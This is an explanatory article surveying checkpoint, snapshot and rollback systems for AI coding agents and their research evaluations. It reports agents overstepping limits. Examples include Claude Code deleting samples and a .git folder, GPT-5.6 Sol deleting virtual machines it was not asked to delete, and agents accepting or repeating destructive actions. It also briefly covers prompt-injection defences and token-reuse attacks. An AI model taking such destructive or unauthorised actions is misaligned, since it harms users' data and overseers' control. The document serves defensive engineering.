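Saving every untracked file can also capture a password file that the developer forgot to ignore. Deleting the file later doesn't remove it from the saved history. This matters most if someone pushes that history to a server where other people can read it. Jujutsu lowers the risk because, by default, it refuses to push commits without a description, and automatically recorded commits usually don't have one.

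A shadow repository normally stays on the same machine as the original files, which limits the added risk. It can still accumulate secrets for a long time. Google states no expiry date for Gemini CLI's snapshots, and Hermes Agent puts the files of all its projects into one shared store. If a snapshot captures a password, the safest response is to change the password.

Large files take up space and slow down every save. Cline advises users to consider turning checkpoints off in very large repositories if performance suffers. Hermes Agent's checkpoints are now off by default because they use considerable storage and most users never use `/rollback`. Low use is a poor reason to turn them off by default, though, since people need a rollback only after something goes wrong, and those who don't expect an accident are unlikely to turn the feature on.

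Limits on the size and number of files saved keep coding tools fast, but they can exclude the data that is hardest to replace. According to Docker, its agent's snapshots skip new files over 2 MiB. Copilot CLI skips files over 10 MB, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it saves none of that turn's changes.

In R82, for example, Claude Code changed a script so that it deleted 50 vocal samples, and the user lost the results of seven selection sessions. Twelve seconds of uncompressed CD-quality stereo take up about 2 MiB, so Docker's limit could have left out many such files. A runaway deletion is also likely to exceed the limit of 500 files. Both limits would do less harm if the tool warned the user before continuing without a copy.

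### Files excluded by ignore rules

Many checkpoint systems reuse Git's ignore rules. Docker Agent's snapshots and the hook script above both leave out ignored files. Cline's stated coverage is "everything, including files not tracked by Git", but that may not include ignored files, because Git applies a project's `.gitignore` in a shadow repository too unless the tool overrides it.

Reusing the rules makes sense for folders of downloaded packages, which can contain tens of thousands of files that a program can download again. It works badly for `.env` and local databases, which may have no other copy. In July 2026, a user on Cursor's forum asked for checkpoints to include ignored files.

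A second list would help by naming ignored files that the tool should save anyway. Codex's ghost commits had an option to add chosen ignored paths to the snapshot. In the hook script, `git add -f .env` after the `git add -A` line would do the same. But this would also put the password in that file into the repository's history, so a separate encrypted backup is a better place for it.

### Histories that the agent can delete

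The most serious objection is that the agent can often delete the saves along with the work. Gemini CLI's snapshots, Hermes Agent's store and Cursor's checkpoints are all stored in the user's folders, so the deletions of home folders in July 2026 would have removed any of them. An agent that deletes a project's `.git` folder removes Aider's commits, the hook's saves and usually Jujutsu's history, since that is often stored in the same project folder.

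Frequent local commits don't protect work when an agent deletes the repository itself. In R74, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository instead of from its build folder and destroyed `.git`, which held at least 76 unpushed commits. Even a commit made minutes earlier would have been unusable as a checkpoint.

A harness could protect its store by running the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that can't write to the store. The harness would run outside the sandbox, so it could keep saving. This works only while the sandbox is on, and in R74 it was off.

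A copy on another machine is more dependable. Pushing each automatic commit to a server would have saved the work in R74, if the agent's login couldn't delete or overwrite branches there. Replit's *Git disaster recovery* describes a separate backup of each app's Git repository, which Replit updates automatically whenever the agent changes code or the owner publishes the app. If the working copy of the repository is damaged, the owner can restore it from the backup.

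## Systems that save a snapshot around every command

A hook that saves only before commands it recognizes as dangerous misses destructive commands that look harmless. Suppose the developer of the website project asks an agent to package the site for release. The agent runs `make package`, which carries out the steps in the project's Makefile. One step, not visible in the command's text, runs a script that builds an archive and then deletes `search.py` and `synonyms.txt`, which the script's author took for leftovers.

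Researchers have built systems that save a snapshot after a set number of steps, before actions they class as destructive, or around every command. The packaging script shows how much the timing of these snapshots matters.

### Saving every few steps

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that defends agents against attacks such as prompt injection. In the paper's tests, the harness saved the environment, including the files and the agent's stored memory, every three steps.

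Suppose the harness saves just before steps 3, 6 and 9, and the agent runs `make package` at step 5. The save from step 3 still holds both source files and lacks only what the agent wrote in steps 3 and 4. But nothing triggers a restore, because the harness rolls back only when a second model flags a tool call as caused by an attacker's instructions, and there is no attacker here. A rollback also returns to the most recent save, so once the harness saves the folder without the two files at step 6, a rollback can't bring them back.

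Even when an attack is real, the rollback may not undo all the damage. The harness saves a snapshot before checking the proposed tool call. If the check detects an attack at step 6, the rollback restores the snapshot saved just before that check, which includes any damage from steps 4 and 5.

Lin and colleagues simulated the tools and measured unsafe behaviour and successful attacks, but not how much data a rollback recovers. In one of their three harnesses, a run lasted at most five steps, which leaves room for only one or two saves.

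Saving at fixed intervals works better for crashes than for deletions. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can also save every three turns so that an evaluation can resume after a crash. People usually notice a crash before the next save, but they may not notice a deletion until several saves later.

### Saving before a destructive action

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves snapshots depending on the type of action. The agent has no access to files, so it sends each proposed action to a separate program, which checks the action and carries it out. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle copies the old contents. The agent can't alter these snapshots, and the user can restore one with a command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots for 30 days.

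Copying one file takes far fewer resources than copying a project, and the copy is always up to date. Chronicle also doesn't depend on anyone judging the action risky. Of the 280 attacks Fokou tried, three got past the checks in the default configuration. One deleted a file in a temporary folder, which the checking model rated low-risk. If that deletion went through the file tool, Chronicle would still have kept a copy.

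The packaging script is a harder case because Chronicle must identify which files to copy, and `make package` names none. Fokou acknowledges that the checks evaluate a command such as `python script.py` without inspecting the script, and doesn't say whether shell commands trigger a snapshot. The tests measured how many harmful actions the system blocked, not whether Chronicle could restore anything.

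The limit of 100 snapshots may also be too low for a runaway deletion. If each deleted file takes up one snapshot, the copy of the first file disappears when the agent deletes the 101st.

### How YoloFS keeps the real files unchanged

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, runs each of the agent's commands in a view of the disk that behaves like the real one, and stores every change separately. It therefore works without detecting destructive commands or predicting which files they will change. The real files stay as they were unless the user accepts the changes with `yolo commit` (unrelated to a Git commit). The user can discard the changes with `yolo abort`.

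YoloFS keeps track of the changes in three places:

- The file store holds the contents of every file that the agent has created or changed. Each has a number instead of a name.
- The override tree lists the paths where the agent's view differs from the real disk. A path can point to a numbered file in the store, to a real file in another location, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- The journal lists every change to the override tree in order, with what each path pointed to before.

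When a command opens a real file for writing, YoloFS first copies the file into the store. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the path as empty. When a command renames a file, YoloFS points the new path to the old location instead of copying the file, even if the file is very large. Any path that isn't in the override tree shows the real file.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command. To do this, it adds a marker to the journal and raises a counter. If a later command writes to a file stored before the marker, YoloFS puts the new version in a new numbered file and keeps the old one. Taking a snapshot therefore doesn't require copying the project.

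To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the journal entries that led to it and loads the resulting override tree. It keeps the abandoned entries so the agent can undo the return.

This protection covers the whole disk, including ignored files, `.git` and the home folder. Commands that the agent runs through YoloFS can't reach the real files behind the view, and YoloFS rejects their attempts to accept changes. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~` this way, it empties the home folder only in its own view.

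### Three commands in YoloFS

In the website project, suppose the agent first raises the number of search results per page and then packages the site.

| Step | New journal entries | Override tree afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command 1: `echo "LIMIT = 20" >> search.py` | `search.py` points to stored file 1 (before: the real file) | `search.py` → file 1 |
| Snapshot 1 | Marker | Unchanged |
| Command 2: `make package` | `site.tar` points to file 2 (before: nothing); `search.py` points to nothing (before: file 1); `synonyms.txt` points to nothing (before: the real file) | `site.tar` → file 2; `search.py` → nothing; `synonyms.txt` → nothing |
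| Snapshot 2 | Marker | Unchanged |
| Return to snapshot 1 | Return marker | `search.py` → file 1 |
| Command 3: `tar cf site.tar index.html search.py synonyms.txt` | `site.tar` points to file 3 (before: nothing) | `search.py` → file 1; `site.tar` → file 3 |

After the second command, YoloFS shows the agent one new file and two deletions. Packaging shouldn't delete source code, so the agent returns to snapshot 1. `search.py` points to stored file 1 again, which contains the developer's uncommitted edits and the agent's new line. `synonyms.txt` is no longer in the override tree, so the agent sees the real file. The agent then builds the archive without the script.

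At the end, the developer reviews an edited `search.py` and a new `site.tar`. If the agent had overlooked the deletions, they would appear in the review too, and both source files would still be on the real disk.

### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects. In each, they asked an agent to do a routine task, such as cleaning build files, running a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) or installing a package. The command for this task also destroyed something. In three projects, the agent could find the destructive step by reading a single script. In the others, the step was hidden behind a Makefile, a longer chain of scripts, or a compiled program without source code.

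Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini CLI let it happen in 9 and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex asked permission in every task to run the command outside its sandbox, but it showed the user only the command, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, Claude Code saw a list of changed files after each command. Although the researchers didn't tell it to look for damage, it noticed the problem and returned to the earlier snapshot in eight tasks, including the cleanup task, where the script also deleted the README and backup files. In the linter task, it reasoned that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool".

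It accepted the damage in the other three:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.
- An installation script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with default settings. Claude considered the new contents safe and expected.
- A program for fixing configuration reset two configuration files. Claude read both and took the changes for legitimate fixes.

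The agent could have read the deployment script before running it, so hidden code doesn't explain that failure. In all three cases, the damage looked like part of the job, which is a concern for cleanup because deletions are expected there. Claude noticed the missing README, which few people would want to lose, but a list like `synonyms.txt` could easily be mistaken for a leftover.

Eight out of 11 is also a rough estimate. Even if the tasks were a random sample of such commands, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The researchers chose projects with only 10 to 41 lines of code to make unexpected effects easier to detect. In a large project, two deletions might appear in a list of thousands of changed files. The only model they tested with YoloFS was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest.

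### Routine tasks and overhead

People will soon turn off a safety system that constantly interrupts them. To measure interruptions, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 tasks that each required one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. The table shows how often the user had to respond before the agent could continue.

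| Location of the files | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Behind a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from work inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't prompt the user because the user can still reject any change. Outside the project, it prompts the user about the file the agent is trying to access. Claude Code and Codex show the command instead, which can be much harder to judge. Codex's longest command for these simple tasks had 330 characters.

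These figures leave out the final review. With one review per task, YoloFS would need 1.4 responses instead of 0.4, which is more than plain Claude Code needs. But one review can cover a whole session. If the averages hold for longer sessions, both need the same number of responses for two operations, and YoloFS needs fewer for three or more.

YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing a 1 GB file took within 2% of the time it took on Ext4, the standard Linux filesystem that YoloFS ran on top of. The number of snapshots didn't affect normal file operations. In a realistic test that involved repeatedly editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, YoloFS took as long as Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds at the end, when it applied changes to more than 100,000 files.

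That test leaves out the copy YoloFS makes when a command first writes to a real file, because the 1 GB file was already in the store. This copy is trivial for source code, but changing one row of a 50 GB local database file could make YoloFS copy all 50 GB. YoloFS may have to copy the file again when a command writes to it after the next snapshot.

YoloFS runs only on Linux, with kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0. It would not have been available to the people who lost files on Windows and Mac computers, including the developer whose 48,218 files disappeared through directory junctions.

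### AgentRewind's separate repository

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a second Git repository outside the project and commits the project's files to it after each model reply and each tool call. It uses low-level Git commands and its own staging area, much like the hook script that saves before a risky command. If the agent deletes the project's `.git` folder, the hook's saves are lost, but AgentRewind's copies of the working files survive unless the agent also finds and deletes the second repository.

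AgentRewind saves the conversation at the same points. When the agent gets stuck, it can get a list of earlier points, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point, without rerunning the earlier commands, and adds the note.

The snapshots leave out `.env` and other secrets, so a rewind doesn't bring back a deleted password file. They also leave out the project's main `.git` folder, so a rewind can't restore a dropped stash or deleted history. A rewind deletes caches and build folders, on the assumption that the agent can recreate them.

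If the user works in the same folder, a rewind can also remove files they added after the chosen point, because the snapshots don't record who made each change. The separate repository should still have a copy, but the user would have to know to look there.

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues created 82 long engineering tasks, each with several requirements. After a failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had missed first. The researchers compared rewinding with three alternatives and ran each three times.

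| After a failed submission | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on the failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model checking every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again could be due to chance. The other gains in tasks solved are statistically significant.

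One task shows why it helps to keep a copy from just before an ordinary command. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalog some files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with repaired versions. An agent that continued from there tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs to the library, and it failed in all 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalog command, kept its library repairs and completed the task.

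Restoring the files matters as much as restoring the conversation. GPT-5.4 solved 43.9% of the tasks when only the conversation was rewound, fewer than when it continued without rewinding. The files still contained changes that no longer appeared in the conversation.

AgentRewind relies on outside feedback to show that the agent is stuck. In the benchmark, this feedback came from the test program, which rejected the agent's work. An agent that deletes `synonyms.txt` in everyday use may get no such signal. Zhuang and colleagues also report no figures for how long the snapshots take or how much space they need.

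### What Crab and DeltaBox save

An agent may have started a test server or loaded a large dataset into memory, and restoring its files doesn't restore those. Crab and DeltaBox can save running programs as well as files.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crab* that saving everything after every turn is correct but adds too much overhead. Their system monitors what each turn does to the operating system and saves only as much as necessary. According to the paper's abstract, which *Kavli Affiliate* reposted, more than three-quarters of turns change nothing that a recovery would need.

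In an example from Daytona, which offers sandboxes for agents, Crab saved nothing after 87 of 100 Claude Code turns, only files after five, and both files and running programs after eight. A turn that only searches the code needs no save, because the previous save still matches the current state.

Crab classifies a turn by its observed effects instead of looking for dangerous commands, so it doesn't matter how harmless `make package` looks. The save from before that turn would still hold the two source files.

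*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of each save by recording only what has changed. In its coding tasks, a step changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory in use. To save, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, puts an empty layer on top for new changes, and records the matching state of the running programs. It does not save for steps that only read data.

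| | Crab | DeltaBox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it saves | Files, or files and running programs, depending on the turn | Files and running programs together |
| Reported cost of saving | Total time within 1.9% of a run without failures | 10.83 milliseconds per save, while the model is working on its next reply |
| Reported result of restoring | Correct recovery in 100% of cases, against 8% with only the conversation | 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 by a slower route |

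The two papers measured different things, so their figures don't show which system is faster. Dong and colleagues measured about 1.07 seconds per save for E2B, an existing sandbox service that saves memory as well as files. They give 10 to 100 milliseconds for an ordinary Btrfs snapshot, which covers only files. *Planarian* (2026) describes another system of this kind, which combines ZFS snapshots with saved processes.

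DeltaBox is mainly meant to let agents try many solutions in parallel or practise during training, not to protect data. It deletes snapshots that the search can no longer return to, which saves memory but could remove the copy a user needs a week later. As Zhong and colleagues point out, neither Crab nor DeltaBox shows which files each command changed, so the user or the agent needs some other way to notice a deletion.

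### Is it still necessary to predict dangerous moments?

Saving around every command keeps *w*, the work at risk, very small throughout the session. Even if agents make more mistakes during cleanup, each mistake causes little permanent loss. This leaves little reason to predict when an agent is likely to delete local files. Saving every time also adds little delay, since a save reportedly takes milliseconds and a model's reply usually takes seconds.

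Prediction can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In the AgentRewind experiment, the model that checked every action cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 34.1%. The checker was small and blocked an action whenever it failed to give a readable answer, so a better one might do less harm. But an unnecessary snapshot only takes a little time and space, so it is a less serious mistake than wrongly blocking a command, which can stop the work.

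Prediction remains useful in some situations, such as with long commands. If a script runs for three hours, writes its results and then deletes them by mistake, the snapshots taken before and after it won't contain the results. Splitting the script into shorter commands or taking snapshots at intervals while it runs would help.

A snapshot can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email or revealing a password. YoloFS therefore blocks access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it. By default, it asks before a command reads anything in the user's home folder.

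Someone also has to notice the damage while the snapshot still exists. Noticing damage is easier than predicting it because the system can list the changes that have already happened. But Claude accepted the damage in three of the 11 YoloFS tasks even though it had the list.

### The danger at the final review

YoloFS doesn't overwrite or delete the real files until the user accepts the changes by running `yolo commit`. Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS prevented harm to the real files in all 11 tasks, but in three this depends on the user rejecting the changes. They didn't test whether users would do so. A user who accepts everything would lose the source folder in the deployment task and the old settings in the other two.

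The user also has to review the changes whose harm is hardest to notice, since the agent has already reversed the ones it found suspicious. In the installation task, the user would see a change to `.env`, which many installers make, and would have to remember that the old version held the only copy of a password.

Zhong and colleagues found that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything. A single review that lists the actual changes is a clear improvement, but after eight hours of agent work the list may cover thousands of files. The review also comes at the end of the session, when the user probably wants to finish.

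The user's own edits are also at risk. Suppose the agent changes `search.py` at eleven, and the developer edits the real file in another window at noon. If the developer accepts the agent's changes at one, YoloFS replaces the newer file with the agent's version, which lacks the noon edits. The review compares the agent's version with the current file, so it would show the developer's lines as removed, but only a careful reader would notice. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts between sessions to other systems.

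Rejecting the changes can destroy work too. `yolo abort` clears the store and the journal, which deletes everything the agent did in the session. If the developer finds one unwanted deletion after eight hours, it is better to leave the changes pending and have the agent restore that file from an earlier snapshot.

Sandboxes have a similar weak point. DeltaBox can restore anything inside its sandbox within milliseconds, but the finished work still has to get into the user's own folder. If a script copies it there and deletes any files in the folder that are missing from the sandbox version, the deletion happens outside the sandbox.

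The simplest remedy is for the user to take one more snapshot, of the real files, just before accepting the changes, using Btrfs, ZFS or an ordinary copy of the affected folders. YoloFS could also do this automatically by moving replaced and deleted files into its store and keeping them for a few weeks. A user who approved the deployment script's changes on Friday could then get the source folder back on Monday.

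## Actions that restoring a checkpoint does not undo

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent. It can also lead the agent to send them again, because the restore removes the agent's memory of sending them.

### A payment made twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, and the system saves a checkpoint.
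2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the transfer. The bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The system restores the checkpoint, which contains no trace of the payment.
5. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference number. Bob now has $1,000.

Payment services usually detect duplicate payments by reference number. If a connection drops and a program can't tell whether a payment went through, it repeats the request with the same reference, and the service returns the first result instead of paying again. In Bob's case, the agent chose the reference after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it and the agent chose a new one. The bank received two transfers with different references, as it would for two genuine payments.

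An ordinary program that picked a random reference after its checkpoint would have the same problem. Programmers can solve it by recording the random value in a log that survives the restore and rerunning the same code. That is harder with a language model because it writes the whole request from scratch and might also change the payment note or split the amount. Even at settings meant to make a model's output repeatable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

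Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint would make an agent repeat a payment, using Claude Code with an open model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they found user reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

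The proposed remedy is a log of irreversible actions that a restore doesn't reset. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log. If only the reference number has changed, the agent gets the bank's earlier response and no money moves. If something important has changed, such as the recipient, the system blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

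Zheng and colleagues haven't built this yet, so their evidence supports their account of the problem but doesn't show that the fix works. The second model could also misjudge a request, because a user's genuine request to pay Bob another $500 after a restore would look much like an agent repeating the first payment. If there is an invoice, a simpler precaution is for the harness to derive the reference from the invoice number, so that a repeated payment carries the same reference.

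### Holding an action until the rest succeeds

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions differently depending on whether it can reverse them. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations at once, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until all the steps have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

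Several methods were tested on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because an earlier step had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan that included them.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as the wrong kind of action | 300 |

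Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The 200 errors with checkpoints occurred when a tool failed or timed out and the retry sent the email again.

Checkpoints did much better at recovering ordinary tasks. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated customer service work, restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 53% of tasks cleanly. Atomix completed 57%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Holding actions back therefore helps mainly when they can't be undone.

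Holding an action in a queue fails when the agent needs a real response to continue. If the agent emails a hotel to ask about a late arrival, Atomix reports only that the email is queued, and the hotel can't reply because it hasn't received it. A group with two irreversible actions, such as two emails, is also a problem because the first may go out before the second fails permanently.

Atomix also doesn't check whether a held action is a good idea. In a separate test, it let through all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a check of each action's content, which stopped all 22. A user who wants to review emails before they go out has to add a separate step for that.

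### Reversing an action afterwards

A compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel reservation or refunding a charge, is a new action that offsets an earlier one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the system to an earlier checkpoint and running a compensating action, if one is available, for each external action taken since.

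Compensation can be incomplete. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and people may still remember an email after a second one asks them to ignore it. Someone also has to write a compensating action for each tool. When Mohammadi and colleagues left these actions out, unwanted effects remained in 35 of 200 trials.

The compensating action for a deletion is to put the data back, which requires a copy. Mohammadi and colleagues list deletions, along with emails and payments, as effects that nobody can undo, but they class file edits as reversible because their system can restore a file's previous contents. A snapshot taken before a file is deleted makes the deletion reversible in the same way.

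### Waiting for a set time or for approval

A delay gives people a fixed time to cancel an action, like the grace period some cloud providers allow after a deletion. Some email programs wait up to 30 seconds before sending a message, but an agent working overnight would wait out that delay hundreds of times before the user woke up.

The remaining option is to have a person approve the action first. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, a user can approve sending particular sensitive data to a particular recipient. The approval works once, and only for that data and recipient. Requiring equally specific approval for deletions would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting three virtual machines other than the three its user had named.

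Restoring a checkpoint can let an agent reuse an approval for an action that nobody approved. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token for the job. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to the point just after it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, it accepts the request.

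Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded in the test, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens. Agent libOS has a related protection, since restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back permissions revoked after the checkpoint was saved. If a crash leaves the outcome of an external action unknown, the runtime marks the action as unresolved instead of repeating it. Zhang doesn't claim that Agent libOS can reverse irreversible actions.

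### Cordon's combined check

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent's commands on a temporary copy of the user's files and holds the agent's emails and other external actions in an outbox. It then checks the file changes and the outbox together, along with the information that led to each of them. It either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as sandbox rules and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is little evidence of how well it handles risks they didn't anticipate.

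In one workflow, a cleanup command deleted many files in a folder the agent had permission to change. A sandbox would have allowed the deletions, but Cordon discarded them because there were more than its policy permitted. Such a limit wouldn't protect `synonyms.txt` if the agent deleted only that file.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways to recover from a failed step. After a Cordon rollback, the task could continue in 15 of 15 trials. After `git restore` or `git reset`, it could continue in none, mostly because untracked files from the failed step remained. Adding `git clean` raised this to 12 of 15, and the other three failed because Git didn't restore changed file permissions. In these trials, leftover untracked files counted as debris, but in a real project some could be the user's own work.

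Cordon can hold back only actions that pass through it. A plugin that contacts a service on its own can still cause effects that Cordon can't reverse. The checks and approvals also increased the average task time from 26 seconds to 31 when every request was approved.

### Checking a restore before it happens

Yusheng Zheng, ACRFence's first author, later worked with another group on a more exact approach. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that decides whether one of these operations is safe before it takes effect. Forking splits a task into alternatives, and merging brings them back together.

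In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent could request approval again or pay L as well.

The checker relies on a record of past actions that the agent can't change and a restore doesn't reset. The checker lists every order of the remaining steps that would finish the task within the school's rules. It then removes any order in which a step could make a result the school still requires impossible. If any orders remain, the system allows all of them and nothing else. Otherwise, it refuses the change and returns a proof that no safe way to continue exists.

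Two plans can each be safe but impossible to keep available together. Suppose a software team must keep both a normal and an emergency release possible. The normal plan requires approval before deployment, while the emergency plan starts with deployment and ends with a report. If the system allows deployment first, it is too late to get the approval the normal plan requires. If it blocks deployment until approval, the emergency plan can't start. The checker therefore rejects the combination.

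Zheng and colleagues proved the core of the method correct in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. The software also passed 19 tests written for the paper and 62 tests of supporting parts. Accepting a change took 0.1 to 53 milliseconds when there were 2 to 128 possible results. The tests used constructed workflows, so they don't show how easily someone could describe a real agent's work in this form.

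That description is the main drawback, because someone has to write down the rules and the required results, and the system has to identify which requests refer to the same action. If it registered Bob's second transfer as a new action, the checker could allow it as long as the rules permitted two payments. ACRFence would need less preparation because a model makes the comparison, but that model can be wrong.

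### How rare rollback is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27, about 6%, offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey defines rollback as reversing the decisions and side effects that a bad piece of stored information caused, which goes well beyond restoring files.

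The 27 works cover three different abilities: correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment or a deletion. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high a count for works that undo external effects. They describe their counts as rough estimates, and much of the survey concerns agents' memory, so 6% is not the share of coding tools that have checkpoints.

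### Which destructive steps a snapshot covers

A forced snapshot is one that the system takes whether or not anyone asks for it. It is enough protection if it is a usable checkpoint for the data and the loss causes no harm elsewhere before someone restores the data. The table assumes a snapshot of the agent's whole machine, stored where the agent cannot access it.

| Destructive step | What the snapshot restores | Does someone need to decide first? |
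| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting or overwriting local files, including ignored ones | All of them | No |
| `git reset --hard`, `git clean` or `git stash drop` | The files and the stash | No |
| Deleting `.git` or the home folder | All of it | No |
| Overwriting a branch on a shared server | Only commits that the machine already had | Yes, because colleagues' newer commits may be missing |
| Dropping tables in a live database on a server | Nothing | Yes, even if the database has its own snapshot |
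| Deleting a cloud volume and its backups | Nothing | Yes |
| Erasing a customer's data at their request | The data that was supposed to disappear | Yes, including how long any copies may remain |

Deleting a live database needs a decision even when a good copy exists, because the loss can disrupt customers before anyone restores the data, as it did at PocketOS.

When a customer asks for their data to be erased, a snapshot taken before the erasure still contains the data. If the system keeps the snapshot for a month, the data also remains for a month, and restoring the snapshot for some other reason would bring the data back into use. Whoever approves the erasure should therefore also set a date for deleting the snapshots.

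*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before deploying a changed agent, and controlling them more strictly. Identifying them is fairly easy for a tool that only sends email but hard for a shell, where a command like `make package` could run a script that deletes a cloud volume. Chen and colleagues therefore block network access for shell commands unless a tool declares that it needs it. With that restriction, a snapshot is enough to undo most local commands, and people need to approve only the actions that reach other systems or are meant to erase data permanently.
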